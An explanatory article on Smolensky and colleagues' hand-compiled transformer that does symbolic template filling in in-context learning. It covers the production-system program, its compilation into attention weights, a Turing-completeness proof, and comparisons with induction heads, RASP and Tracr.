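# Smolensky and colleagues on how transformers could process symbols in in-context learning

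## The dispute over neural networks and symbols, and the task chosen to study it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind large language models. Its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, ordinarily come from training on data. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) describe a modified transformer whose weights come from a program instead. They wrote symbolic rules that take one worked example of a pattern, extract the pattern and fill it with new symbols. They then wrote compilers that translate the rules into weights. Because they designed the whole network, they know what every neuron and connection contributes to the answer.

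Smolensky and colleagues mainly claim that a transformer can manipulate abstract symbols exactly, by a mechanism that a person can read. They do not claim that training produces the same mechanism in language models. Even this modest claim conflicts with a long-running argument in cognitive science that neural networks are the wrong kind of machine for working with symbols.

### The critique and Smolensky's answer

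The best-known statement of that argument is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which compares two accounts of the mind. On the classical account, thinking operates on structured symbolic expressions, roughly as a digital computer does. On the connectionist account, thinking is activity spreading through a network of simple units along weighted connections.

Their example is a machine that infers A from "A&B". A classical machine writes "A&B" on a tape, and that expression contains "A" as a part. The machine can therefore follow a general rule that derives P from any expression of the form P&Q, however long P and Q are. In the connectionist machine, one node stands for "A&B" and another for "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The node for "A&B" has no part that means A. The structure in its label is only for the human reader,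 and the network would run the same way under any other labels.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main reason for thinking that a missing part-whole relation matters was systematicity, the fact that some mental abilities come together. An English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorized a phrase book might well be able to say one and not the other, since a person can learn any line of a phrase book without the rest. The two abilities should come together if sentences and thoughts have parts that can change places, but their pairing is unexplained if each thought is a single unstructured node. Fodor and Pylyshyn also appealed to productivity, the capacity to form an unlimited number of thoughts by finite means, but relied on it less because connectionists could deny that human capacities are unlimited even in principle. They accepted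 that networks could implement a classical symbol system, but rejected connectionism as an account of thought at the level of representations.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus renewed the criticism in 2001. Smolensky and colleagues cite Marcus for the view that neural networks cannot bind variables, that is, assign a value to a placeholder such as *x* and then operate on whatever value it holds. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support* (2025), a study of the internal mechanisms of language models, cites the same work for the hypothesis that human-like abstraction requires innate machinery for symbols.

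Smolensky had been arguing the other side since 1987. His tensor product representation, set out most fully in 1990, encodes a symbol structure as a vector, a list of numbers that can serve as the activity of a group of units. One vector stands for each role in the structure (say, "first place") and another for each filler (say, the symbol B). Multiplying a role by its filler binds the two, and adding the products gives a single vector for the whole structure. If the role vectors are suitably chosen, a further operation can recover the filler of any role. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky later described a research program that aimed to use a similar approach to compute the functions that cognitive scientists define over symbols. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support* counts the 1990 work among the demonstrations that networks can have some key properties of symbolic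 systems "at least in principle", which is a fair description of what such a demonstration can show.

By 2022 the position had become a hypothesis about intelligence in general. In *Neurocompositional computing*, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) proposed that human-level intelligence needs representations that have compositional structure and also lie in a continuous space, where similar things have similar encodings and gradual learning is possible. Many had thought these two properties incompatible. In the 2024 paper, Smolensky and colleagues suspect that transformers owe their success to meeting both conditions. The paper doesn't establish this, but it does give a worked case of a transformer-like network that meets them.

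### In-context learning and the parts of a transformer

Smolensky and colleagues chose to reproduce in-context learning, which means doing a new task from examples given in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the concept in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model that could do this with a few examples. The name can be confusing because the "learning" happens while the model processes a prompt, after training has ended.

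A transformer takes its prompt as a sequence of symbols, each at a numbered position. At every position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the symbol there. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so the residual stream accumulates information with each layer.

Attention is the operation that carries information from one position to another. From the residual stream $x_n$ at position $n$, a layer computes three further vectors by multiplying with three weight matrices: a query $q_n$, a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$. To update position $N$, the layer compares the query $q_N$ with the keys of the positions open to it, using the dot product $q_N \cdot k_n$, which is large when the two vectors align. It converts these scores into proportions $a_{Nn}$ that sum to one, and adds the weighted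 sum of the values to the residual stream:

$$x_N \leftarrow x_N + \sum_n a_{Nn}\, v_n$$

The query specifies which features to search for, the key holds the features a position can be matched on, and the value is the information transferred when there is a match. Standard layers usually run several of these operations in parallel and also contain a small network that processes each position separately. To generate text, the model uses the final vector at the last position to choose the next symbol, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

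### What the authors ask

Smolensky and colleagues ask how *any* neural network with fairly standard, general-purpose mechanisms could do in-context learning, and whether the transformer's own operations and the insights of classic symbolic AI can help to design one. They list but set aside three other questions that would interest most readers: how training produces a network that can do in-context learning, how trained transformers actually do it, and how it is possible at all, though they say they come close to answering the third for their modified type of transformer.

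The retreat is practical, because trained networks are opaque and researchers have few hypotheses about them precise enough to test. Smolensky and colleagues build a network to obtain such hypotheses, following the physicist Richard Feynman's dictum "what I cannot create, I do not understand". They would regard it as a vindication of symbolic theory if the mechanisms they built turned out to operate in trained language models, but the construction alone cannot show that trained models use these mechanisms.

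The paper's versions differ in how prominently they state this distinction. The first version, of October 2024, had five authors: Paul Smolensky, Roland Fernandez, Zhenghao Herbert Zhou, Mattia Opper and Jianfeng Gao. It stated in the body that the work addressed computability (what a network could do with suitable weights) and not learnability (what training leads it to do). Adam Davies joined as an author for the journal version, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in November 2025, which moved this caveat to the abstract. The revised abstract also refers to decades of "critiques" of neural networks, where the original had "predictions". A shorter workshop version by Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, is less cautious. Its two-sentence abstract describes a fully explainable transformer that "perfectly performs"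 its task, and does not mention learnability.

### Why the symbols are meaningless

Much research on in-context learning tests whether a model can answer "Madrid" for Spain after seeing France paired with Paris, or infer a function from pairs of numerical vectors. Smolensky and colleagues avoid both kinds of task because neural networks have long been known to follow associations of meaning and fit numerical functions well. The critics did not dispute this. Their objection concerned how networks handle patterns of symbols, regardless of what the symbols mean.

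Consider the prompt `Q twice x A x x Q twice a A`, where Q opens a question and A opens an answer. The correct continuation is `a a`. A language model that produces it may have inferred the pattern from the example, or it may have used the English meaning of "twice", learned in training. Replacing the word separates these two possibilities. In `Q thrice x A x x Q thrice a A`, the pattern still gives `a a`, but the English meaning of "thrice" would give three copies. `GBq3` has no English meaning, and the correct continuation of `Q GBq3 x A x x Q GBq3 a A` is again `a a`. For the same reason, the paper's test data consist largely of random two-letter strings, with punctuation marks between them.

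### The task: templatic generation

The authors call their task templatic generation. The model must infer a pattern, or template, from one question-answer example and apply it to new symbols. In one prompt, the task is to translate an English passive sentence into the notation of predicate logic. The example pairs the question `Q the program was translated by a compiler` with the answer `A translated ( a compiler , the program )`. The prompt then gives a new question, `Q my big dog was chased by a small black cat`, and ends with a bare `A`.

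The continuation is `chased ( a small black cat , my big dog )`. It follows the template `Q x was V by y A V ( y , x )`, where *x*, *V* and *y* are open slots and the rest is fixed.

The formal definition works from the top down, dividing a complete string (prompt plus continuation) into four regions: the question and answer of the example, then the question and answer of the new case. The prompt ends just after the "A" that opens the fourth region, and the task is to supply the rest.

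Each region is a sequence of fields, each a stretch of one or more symbols that fills one place in the template. Fields are either delimiters, such as "was" and "by", or slots, which Smolensky and colleagues call constituents. Delimiters and slots alternate, starting with the delimiter Q in a question and A in an answer, and no field occurs twice in a region. The new case follows the example in that both questions have the same sequence of fields, and so do both answers.

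The remaining conditions govern what the fields contain:

- A delimiter has the same content wherever it occurs in the whole string.
- A slot has the same content in a question and in the answer to it, but different content in the example and in the new case.
- An answer may use only slots that occur in its question. It can reorder them or leave some out, and it can introduce delimiters of its own, such as the brackets above.
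- No symbol occurs more than once within a region.

Under these rules, Smolensky and colleagues hold, a single example determines the correct continuation. The ban on repeated symbols is the most artificial rule, and they describe it as a provisional way to simplify matching and copying strings. It excludes the "twice" prompts from the formal task, because their answers repeat a symbol. It also excludes the rule for dividing one fraction by another in its usual notation, so they had to use doubled brackets and slashes as distinct symbols.

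The paper's main example, Swap, is closer to turning a passive sentence into an active one, because the answer exchanges two strings around a fixed symbol. The prompt contains an example, `Q B C V D E A D E V B C`, followed directly by the new case, `Q F G V J K L A`. The correct continuation is `J K L V F G`. The letters are in alphabetical order only to help the reader. The template is `Q x V y A y V x`, where V is a delimiter, unlike the *V* in the passive template.

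| Region | Symbols | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Question of the example | Q B C V D E | Q, *x* = B C, V, *y* = D E |
| Answer of the example | A D E V B C | A, *y* = D E, V, *x* = B C |
| Question of the new case | Q F G V J K L | Q, *x* = F G, V, *y* = J K L |
| Answer of the new case | A J K L V F G | A, *y* = J K L, V, *x* = F G |

Nothing in the prompt marks where a slot begins or ends. The slots can also change length. *y* holds two symbols in the example and three in the new case, so a procedure that copied symbols from the same numbered places would fail. A working procedure has to find the boundaries by comparing regions of the prompt, and Smolensky and colleagues' program does this before it generates anything.

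### Thirteen properties of symbolic computation

To answer the possible objection that swapping two strings is trivial, Smolensky and colleagues list 13 properties that they regard as fundamental to symbolic computation and show how many of them Swap already requires. The list covers the same features as Fodor and Pylyshyn's and Marcus's accounts, but divides them more finely.

| Property | Where it appears in Swap |
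|---|---|
| Parts of a representation act as wholes | J K L moves as a unit |
| Parts keep their identity in different positions | B C is the same string in question and answer |
| Parts belong to types | The prompt has two regions of the question type |
| Structure is hierarchical | Symbols lie within fields, and fields within regions |
| A type has a characteristic sequence of roles | Every question runs Q, *x*, V, *y* |
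| A role is a variable with a value | *x* has the value F G |
| Copying a part copies its roles and their values | The new answer takes over the values in the new question |
| The smallest parts are symbols | Q and B have no parts |
| Structures can contain others of their own type (recursion) | Absent |
| Processing can branch according to structure | At each step, either the current field continues or the next one starts |
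| Processing can bind a value to a role | J becomes the start of *y* in the new answer |
| Processing can extract the value of a role | J comes from *y* in the new question |
| Processing of a whole combines the results for its parts | Present within one template, absent across several |

Smolensky and colleagues count 11 of the 13 properties as used in Swap. The two exceptions are recursion and the last property in its full form, which would require combining several templates from several examples. Swap does build its answer field by field, so it arguably has the last property in part. Recursion is the more serious gap because Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from productivity depended on it. They explained the unlimited supply of thoughts by the building of expressions from other expressions. Templatic generation therefore tests the part of their critique that concerns variables, parts and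 structure-sensitive rules, and leaves unlimited embedding for later work.

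## The symbolic program that finds and fills a template

Smolensky and colleagues wrote their program as a production system, a set of rules that each have a condition and an action. If certain variables have certain values, the rule sets other variables. The logician Emil Post introduced such systems in 1943 as a general mechanism of computation. By 1975, when Davis and King surveyed them in *An Overview of Production Systems*, researchers had applied them to a wide range of problems.

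Allen Newell and Herbert Simon applied productions to the human mind, using them to model how people solve puzzles. In these theories, working memory holds what a person has in mind, and long-term memory holds a large stock of productions. When the contents of working memory satisfy a production's condition, its action changes those contents, which may satisfy the condition of another production. The best-known descendants are John Anderson's ACT-R and Soar, which John Laird developed with Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. ACT-R carries out one matching production at a time, while in Soar all matching productions add to working memory in parallel before the system selects what to do.

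Neural networks had run production systems before. Touretzky and Hinton (1988), in *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, built one partly to show that connectionist models could represent and use explicit rules. Their paper appeared the same year as Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique.

Smolensky and colleagues call their language PSL, for Production System Language. It keeps the condition-action rules but simplifies the control. In ACT-R or Soar, the contents of working memory largely determine which production acts next, whereas in PSL the programmer fixes the order in advance and the conditions determine only where, if anywhere, each production applies. In their 2025 workshop abstract, Smolensky and colleagues place the language "in a family of leading models of the human cognitive architecture". This describes where PSL comes from, and they offer no evidence that people fill templates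 by following this particular program.

### One production per layer

PSL programs run on an abstract machine that resembles a transformer but contains only symbols. Each position in the prompt has a set of variables. The machine starts with values for two of them, the position's number and its symbol, and the program computes the rest. These include the position's region, its field and its index, which is 0 for the first symbol of a field and 1 for later ones.

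The machine has a sequence of layers, and each layer applies one production to all positions in parallel. A production refers to two positions, the position $N$ to update and a position $n$ that supplies information, which may be $N$ itself. For every $N$, the machine looks for an $n$ that satisfies the production's condition together with $N$, and then sets variables at $N$. If several positions qualify as $n$, the machine uses the leftmost. If none does, $N$ stays the same. The programmer can also mark a group of productions as a repeat block, which the machine repeats until nothing changes.

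After the last layer, the machine creates the next position by copying every variable of the current position except its number. The program therefore generates a symbol by overwriting the symbol at the last position with the one that should come next.

For the Swap prompt, parsing should give the following values. XQ and XA are the question and answer of the example, and CQ and CA are those of the new case.

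| Positions | Symbols | Region | Field | Index of each symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | XQ | Q | 0 |
| 2–3 | B C | XQ | *x* | 0, 1 |
| 4 | V | XQ | V | 0 |
| 5–6 | D E | XQ | *y* | 0, 1 |
| 7 | A | XA | A | 0 |
| 8–9 | D E | XA | *y* | 0, 1 |
| 10 | V | XA | V | 0 |
| 11–12 | B C | XA | *x* | 0, 1 |
| 13 | Q | CQ | Q | 0 |
| 14–15 | F G | CQ | *x* | 0, 1 |
| 16 | V | CQ | V | 0 |
| 17–19 | J K L | CQ | *y* | 0, 1, 1 |
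| 20 | A | CA | A | 0 |

These values encode a parse tree, although no position stores a link to any other. J, K and L form one string because they are neighbours with the same field value. That string is in the new question because all three also have the region value CQ. Smolensky and colleagues take this method from GLOM, Geoffrey Hinton's proposal for representing parts and wholes in a neural network. In GLOM, the parts of one object share a vector.

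### Parsing the prompt

The program begins by giving every position its own number as a provisional field name, so that all fields start out different and later productions can merge them. (The program's real names for *x*, V and *y* in Swap are therefore 2, 4 and 5.)

The program then finds the regions. It labels the first position XQ and the second occurrence of Q as the start of CQ. Each label spreads to the right through a repeat block, in which a position without a region copies its left neighbour's region. The label moves one position per pass, so XQ takes eleven passes to reach position 12, where the second Q stops it. The program relabels the first A as the start of XA and the second A as the start of CA, and XA spreads in the same way.

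The program next identifies the delimiters. It treats any symbol that occurs in both questions as a delimiter, because delimiters stay fixed while the contents of slots change. In Swap, this symbol is V. The production that marks V in the example's question is the only one in the program that uses information from further to the right, in this case from the new question. Two more productions give the same type and field to V in the new question and in the example's answer.

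This step assumes that the slots in the two cases have no symbols in common. The definition of the task requires each slot to have different content in the two cases, but does not explicitly prevent a symbol from appearing in one slot in the example and another in the new case. In `Q B V D A D V B Q D V J A`, D fills *y* in the example and *x* in the new case. The answer should begin with J, but the program as listed in 2024 would mark D as a delimiter and begin the answer with D.

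The program next matches the slots. A non-delimiter symbol that occurs in both the question and the answer of the example belongs to the same slot in both places, so D in the answer takes the field of D in the question. Smolensky and colleagues use a simplified version of this production to show why a position should copy from the leftmost match. If two positions only had to hold the same symbol, each could copy the other's field. With the leftmost rule, the later position copies from the earlier one, and the earlier one can only copy from itself. Any symbols still unclassified in the example's answer become delimiters that belong only to the answer, such as the brackets in the predicate-logic template. All other unclassified symbols become slot symbols.

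The new question has no slots yet, because F, G, J, K and L do not occur in the example. The program's most complex production assigns them by copying the field sequence of the first question. The slot after Q in the example is *x*, so F, which follows Q in the new question, also gets *x*. Likewise, J follows V and gets *y*. A repeat block then extends each slot to the right until the next delimiter, so *y* can hold two symbols in one case and three in the other. Finally, the program sets the index to 0 wherever the field changes and, at the last position of the prompt, switches a goal variable from parsing to generation.

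The full listing in the October 2024 version has 31 productions, 24 for parsing and 7 for generation, although the discussion in the same version gives the number as 29. Eight of the 31 are bookkeeping productions that copy values from the left neighbour into auxiliary variables so that a later production can test them.

### Generating the answer

The program generates text mainly through two operations. ContField continues the current string, and NextField, which takes up to three productions, starts the next one.

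| Production | Condition | Action at $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| ContField | The symbol at $n-1$ equals the symbol at $N$; $n-1$ is in CQ; $n$ has index 1 | Copy the symbol and field of $n$ |
| NextField 1 | ContField did not apply; $n-1$ is in XA and has the same field as $N$; $n$ has index 0 | Store the field of $n$ as the next field |
| NextField 2 | ContField did not apply; $n$ is in CQ, has the stored field and has index 0 | Copy the symbol and field of $n$ |
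| NextField 3 | Neither ContField nor NextField 2 applied; $n$ is in XA, has the stored field and has index 0 | Copy the symbol and field of $n$ |

NextField 3 handles delimiters that occur only in answers. If the template turns `x V y` into `y was V by x`, the new question contains no "was" to copy, so the program takes it from the example's answer. Flags record when a production has applied and block the later ones.

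Swap needs no such delimiter, and its six output symbols come about as follows.

| Current symbol | Operation | Reason for the choice | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | NextField | *y* follows A in the example's answer, and *y* now begins with J | J |
| J | ContField | K follows J within *y* | K |
| K | ContField | L follows K within *y* | L |
| L | NextField | V follows *y* in the example's answer | V |
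| V | NextField | *x* follows V in the example's answer, and *x* now begins with F | F |
| F | ContField | G follows F within *x* | G |

L itself does not mark the end of a string. In the new question, the only position directly after an L holds the A that opens the answer. A new field begins there, so the position has index 0 and fails ContField's condition. Because ContField has no match, NextField 1 goes to the example's answer and finds the position after the end of *y*, which is position 10, in field V. NextField 2 then finds V in the new question and copies it.

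ContField would be ambiguous if symbols could repeat. If J occurred twice in the new question, followed by K the first time and M the second, the leftmost match would give K both times. The artificial ban on repeated symbols within a region prevents this.

The productions also don't test whether the answer is finished. The machine stops on a separate condition, such as generating a special symbol. Most of the prompts Smolensky and colleagues wrote to test the network end the example with a period, which the program reproduces like any other delimiter.

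### Comparison with induction heads

ContField works much like an induction head. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that trained transformers contain pairs of attention heads (single attention operations) in different layers that work together. The first head records the preceding symbol at each position. The second, the induction head, uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Olsson and colleagues suggested, on detailed but indirect evidence, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In PSL, one of the bookkeeping productions corresponds to the first head and ContField corresponds to the second, though ContField copies a symbol outright, while an induction head only makes it more probable.

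This is not enough at the fifth step of Swap, where the current symbol is V and the symbol after V in the new question is J. A mechanism that repeated what came next in that question would output J and produce the answer `J K L V J K L`, but the correct symbol is F. NextField has to match on the field rather than on the symbol, using the example's answer to determine which slot comes next and the new question to determine what that slot now contains. Smolensky and colleagues call NextField "considerably more abstract" than ContField for this reason. The difference also makes it possible to test two accounts of trained models against each other, because copying by induction heads alone would fail at the boundaries between fields.

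### How much PSL can compute

Smolensky and colleagues prove that PSL is Turing-complete, which means that a PSL program exists for every function that any computer could compute, not only for filling templates. The proof uses the Turing machine, a standard idealized computer with an endless tape of cells that each hold a symbol, a head that is at one cell at a time, and an internal state. The machine follows a table of instructions of the form $\sigma_0, S_0 \Rightarrow \sigma_1, S_1, \delta$. This means that if the state is $\sigma_0$ and the head is at symbol $S_0$, the machine writes $S_1$, changes its state to $\sigma_1$ and moves the head one cell in direction $\delta$, left or right.

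In the PSL version, each position represents a cell of the tape and has three variables. One holds the symbol, one holds the machine's current state, and one is a head marker, which is 1 where the head is and 0 elsewhere. Five productions carry out each instruction:

1. If the head is at $N$ and the state and symbol are $\sigma_0$ and $S_0$, write $S_1$ and $\sigma_1$ at $N$ and change the head marker to L or R.
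2. If the position to the right of $N$ has the marker L, set the marker at $N$ to 1 and copy the new state.
3. If the position to the left of $N$ has the marker R, do the same.
4. If $N$ has the marker L or R, reset it to 0.
5. Copy the state from the position with the marker 1 to every position.

Suppose the head is at the middle of three cells, that cell holds B, and the instruction is to write X and move right. The middle cell's symbol changes to X and its marker to R. The right-hand cell then gets the head and the new state, the middle cell's marker returns to 0, and the new state spreads to all three cells. A program for the whole machine lists five such productions for every instruction and repeats the list until no production applies.

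The table of instructions is part of the program here, so a network compiled from it would have that table in its weights. Another construction moves the table into the prompt. Each of the first positions stores one instruction in five extra variables, and the input for the computation follows. The program's first production is replaced by one that looks up the stored instruction matching the current state and symbol. Five productions in one repeat block can then run any Turing machine whose table the prompt supplies. Smolensky and colleagues compare this to in-context learning, since the same network performs a different task when its prompt changes. The comparison is imperfect because this prompt has to set special variables directly, while an ordinary prompt supplies only a sequence of symbols. They also note that Dale Schuurmans and colleagues had just built a universal Turing machine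 from a pretrained language model, with 2,027 productions.

The proofs assume a machine that differs from an ordinary language model in several ways:

- The tape needs unlimited positions. Any actual network has a fixed number, and in the default settings of the authors' simulator each variable, including the position number, has room for only 96 values. Physical computers also have finite memory, so this is the usual idealization.
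- The layers must repeat for as long as the computation lasts. A standard transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each symbol.
- Information must travel from later positions to earlier ones, for example when the head moves left. Language models that generate text usually allow attention only to the current and earlier positions.

In 2021 Jorge Pérez and colleagues had already shown that transformers are Turing-complete if they use hard attention, which selects certain positions instead of weighting them all. Smolensky and colleagues state that this result "can in effect be derived" from their own. That claim is too strong if it refers to transformers without the additions just listed. In the appendices to the journal version, Smolensky and colleagues describe repeating layers and copying a position's full set of variables to the next position as variations beyond the standard transformer.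 The program for templates depends on both, and on one production that looks ahead.

### Composition and recursion

Templatic generation leaves out recursion and the combination of several templates. Because PSL is Turing-complete, some PSL program can handle both, but it might have to simulate a tape step by step. This doesn't show that the method of labelling fields and copying their contents extends to nested structures. Each position has only one region variable and one field variable, so a symbol in a swap nested inside another swap would need two values for the same variable. Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge that recursion poses "a number of challenges" for the encoding.

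Smolensky and colleagues propose extending the program to nested function evaluation, in which the prompt defines functions instead of giving a worked example. One prompt defines `swap (x, y) → y x` and `twice (x) → x x`, then asks for the value of `swap (twice (ab), swap (c, d))`. The program would alternate between two behaviours. In *copy*, which resembles ContField, it repeats symbols from an expression too complex to resolve at once. When it reaches a part that a definition covers directly, such as `twice (ab)`, it switches to *eval* and writes the result, `abab`. The inner swap becomes `dc`. The continuation then contains the simpler expression `swap (abab, dc)`, which the program can evaluate to `d c a b a b`. Because it writes intermediate results into its own output, the program can work on one level at a time instead of labelling every level at once.

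This task also requires strings with repeated symbols, which ContField cannot copy reliably in its present form. In October 2024, Smolensky and colleagues described the extension as current work with preliminary results, but gave no full program or test scores. The abstract of their November 2025 journal version presents templatic generation and Turing-completeness as results, but not nested function evaluation.

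## How the program becomes the weights of a transformer

The machine that runs PSL works on symbols directly, whereas a transformer works on vectors, and its attention can only match queries with keys and add values. Smolensky and colleagues therefore use two compilers to turn a PSL program into transformer weights. The first translates each production into QKVL, a symbolic language whose instructions describe queries, keys and values. The second turns those instructions into the weight matrices of a Discrete-Attention-only Transformer, or DAT. ContField, the production that continues the current string, is short enough to trace through both compilers.

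### From a production to a query, a key and a value

In QKVL, each position has an input, a query, a key, a value and an output, all of which are lists of variables with their values. A query matches a key if every variable set in the query has the same value in the key. Other variables in the key make no difference. When the query at position $N$ matches the key at position $n$, the output at $N$ is the input at $N$ with the entries of the value at $n$ written over it.

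The simpler form of ContField tests the symbol before $n$, the region before $n$ (which must be CQ, the new question) and the index of $n$. Bookkeeping productions have already stored the preceding symbol and region at $n$, so $N$ can get all this information from one position. The compiler turns the condition into a query and a key, and the action into a value. In the Swap example, suppose the network has just generated J at position 21. The K that should come next is at position 18.

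| Part | Rule that the compiler writes | Result in Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Query at 21 | Previous symbol = own symbol; previous region = CQ; index = 1 | J, CQ, 1 |
| Key at 18 | Previous symbol, previous region and index = own values | J, CQ, 1 |
| Value at 18 | Symbol and field = own values; region = CA; index = 1 | K, *y*, CA, 1 |

Every position computes all three by the same rules, since any position may turn out to be $N$ or $n$.

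Some conditions concern $N$ alone. For example, ContField should apply only if the goal variable at $N$ is set to generation. Attention can only compare a query with a key, so the compiler puts the goal of $N$ in the query and the constant "generation" in every key. If $N$ is still parsing, no key matches and the production does nothing. The full form of ContField has five tests, including this one and a comparison of fields.

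### From symbols to numbers

The DAT gives each variable its own block of neurons, with one neuron for each possible value. The neuron for the current value has activity 1 and the rest have activity 0 (a one-hot encoding). If a variable has no value, its whole block is 0. The simulator's default is 41 blocks of 96 neurons, so the residual stream at each position consists of 3,936 numbers.

Each layer computes the query, key and value from its input vector $i$ with a weight matrix and a constant vector, the bias. For the key, this is

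$$k = iW_k + b_k$$

The second compiler starts with all weights at zero and adds something for each QKVL instruction:

- To copy one variable into another, it puts an identity matrix (1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere) in the part of $W$ that connects their blocks. The one-hot pattern then arrives unchanged.
- To set a constant, it puts the constant's one-hot pattern in the bias.
- To exclude a constant, it puts the reverse pattern in the bias, with 0 for that constant and 1 for every other value.
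- To change a position number by one, it uses a matrix with its 1s next to the diagonal. The bookkeeping productions find a position's left neighbour in this way.

In the three-test form of ContField, the query matrix has one identity block, the key matrix has three, and the value matrix has two. At the default size, these blocks contain 576 ones, and the biases contain four more. The layer's other weights, over 46 million, are zero.

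### Attention and update in Swap

The query and the key each have a 1 in the same place for every test that succeeds, so their dot product counts the successes. The DAT divides this count by the number of variables tested, $m$:

$$\text{score}(N,n) = \frac{q_N \cdot k_n}{m}$$

Smolensky and colleagues write the divisor as the squared length of the query, which equals $m$ when every tested block is one-hot. The layer accepts only a score of exactly 1. As in PSL, it uses the leftmost match and changes nothing if there is none. With J at position 21, the scores include these:

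| Position | Symbol | Previous symbol J? | Previous region CQ? | Index 1? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | E | No (D) | No (XQ) | Yes | 1/3 |
| 15 | G | No (F) | Yes | Yes | 2/3 |
| 18 | K | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| 19 | L | No (K) | Yes | Yes | 2/3 |

Standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn scores into proportions. With the raw counts here, softmax would give K only about 30% of the attention and blend in values from every other position. Larger query weights could widen the gaps between scores until almost all the attention fell on K.

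They would not help when nothing should match. After L, ContField has to fail so that NextField can supply V. G, K, L and the A at the end of the prompt then each pass two of the three tests. A network that chose the highest-scoring position, or the leftmost in a tie, would copy G. The DAT requires a perfect score, so ContField copies nothing.

Once the layer has found $n$, it updates position $N$:

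$$o_N = \text{DATnorm}(i_N + 2v_n)$$

In each block, DATnorm sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. It leaves an empty block empty. In the symbol block, J changes to K as follows.

| Step | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at position 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the value from position 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| After DATnorm | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Any factor greater than 1 would work in place of 2, but with a factor of 1, J and K would tie. The field block already holds *y*, so its entry rises from 1 to 3 and DATnorm returns it to 1. Variables that the production does not set have empty blocks in $v_n$ and keep their old values. Position 22 then starts from this updated state, with K as its symbol.

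### Variables without blocks of their own

A trained network is unlikely to reserve separate neurons for each variable. Smolensky and colleagues therefore show that the scheme does not depend on the blocks. They treat the state at a position as a tensor product representation, with the variables as roles and their values as fillers:

$$T = \sum_i r_i \otimes f_i$$

One-hot role vectors give the blocks described above. With other role vectors, each neuron can take part in encoding several variables. Take two variables, symbol and previous symbol, with role vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and let J be $(1,0)$ and K be $(0,1)$. The state at position 18, where the symbol is K and the previous symbol is J, becomes

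$$T = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four numbers are nonzero, and none belongs to one variable alone. Multiplying the symbol's role vector by $T$ still gives $(0,1)$, which is K.

Matching also carries over if the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The products of different roles are then zero, and the dot product of two states reduces to a comparison of their values, variable by variable:

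$$T \cdot T' = \sum_i f_i \cdot f'_i$$

If the value vectors also have length 1, each term is at most 1 and reaches 1 only when the two values are the same. Dividing by the number of variables tested again gives 1 only for a perfect match. To update a variable, the network reads out its old value, subtracts it and adds the new one:

$$T \leftarrow T + r \otimes (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})$$

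In the appendices to the journal version, Smolensky and colleagues refine the scheme by grouping variables that have the same possible values, such as all those that hold a region. Only variables in the same group then share neurons.

This is a mathematical argument, and the software uses only the one-hot version. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic. If the vectors for two symbols had a dot product of 0.9, confusing the symbols would give a score of 2.9/3 instead of 2/3, and a small error could cause the wrong position to be taken for a match. One-hot vectors avoid this because any two different values are equally dissimilar. But they also prevent the DAT from benefiting from similar encodings for similar things, which was half of what Smolensky and McCoy required of an intelligent system in their 2022 hypothesis.

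### What the tests verify

Smolensky and colleagues first tested the DAT on nine prompts of their own, including a Swap, two sentences to turn into the passive and the division of one fraction by another. It completed all nine correctly. In one, the example turns `john loves mary` into `mary hugs john .`, and the DAT answered the new question, `sue loves bill`, with `bill hugs sue .`

They then ran the DAT on the first 1,000 items from each of four parts of their data set. The standard part has templates with one, two or four slots, each holding one, two or four symbols. Each of the other parts changes one feature, using upper-case symbols in the slots instead of lower-case ones, strings of seven symbols, or seven slots. The DAT scored 100% on all four parts, while trained models had trouble with the last three.

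The comparison is not quite like for like. These three parts are hard for a trained model because they differ from its training data, and the DAT has no training data. For the DAT, an upper-case symbol is one more one-hot vector, and a longer string only means that ContField applies more often. The 4,000 items do check whether the program, the two compilers and the simulator contain mistakes, which is useful because the program has 31 interacting rules.

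The items also don't cover every prompt that the formal definition of the task allows. The grammar that generated the data set doesn't let the example and the new case share slot symbols. The program can therefore score perfectly and still fail on `Q B V D A D V B Q D V J A`, where D fills a slot in both the example and the new case.

### RASP, Tracr and Transformer Programs

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed an earlier programming language for transformers, RASP, in 2021. Its basic object is a whole sequence, whereas PSL's is a position with many variables. To reverse `abcde`, a RASP program finds the length, 5, computes the sequence 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and selects the symbols at those positions, counting from 0. Attention selects the symbols, and the MLP, the small network in each layer that processes positions separately, does the arithmetic. PSL productions only compare and copy, so the DAT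 needs no MLP.

In 2023 Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler from RASP to transformer weights. They wanted networks with known mechanisms for testing whether interpretability tools give correct explanations, and the DAT could be used in the same way. Like the DAT, Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. But Tracr's variables are the program's intermediate results, each stored in a new place, whereas a production in the DAT overwrites a variable's old value.

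Smolensky and colleagues argue that PSL makes complex programs easier to write. A basic attention operation in RASP compares one property of each position with one property of another, and Tracr cannot compile combinations of these comparisons. In PSL, ContField makes five tests in one layer. Smolensky and colleagues also see it as an advantage that PSL programs can repeat layers and carry variables over to the next position, which RASP cannot express. But a language without these features stays closer to the transformers that people actually use.

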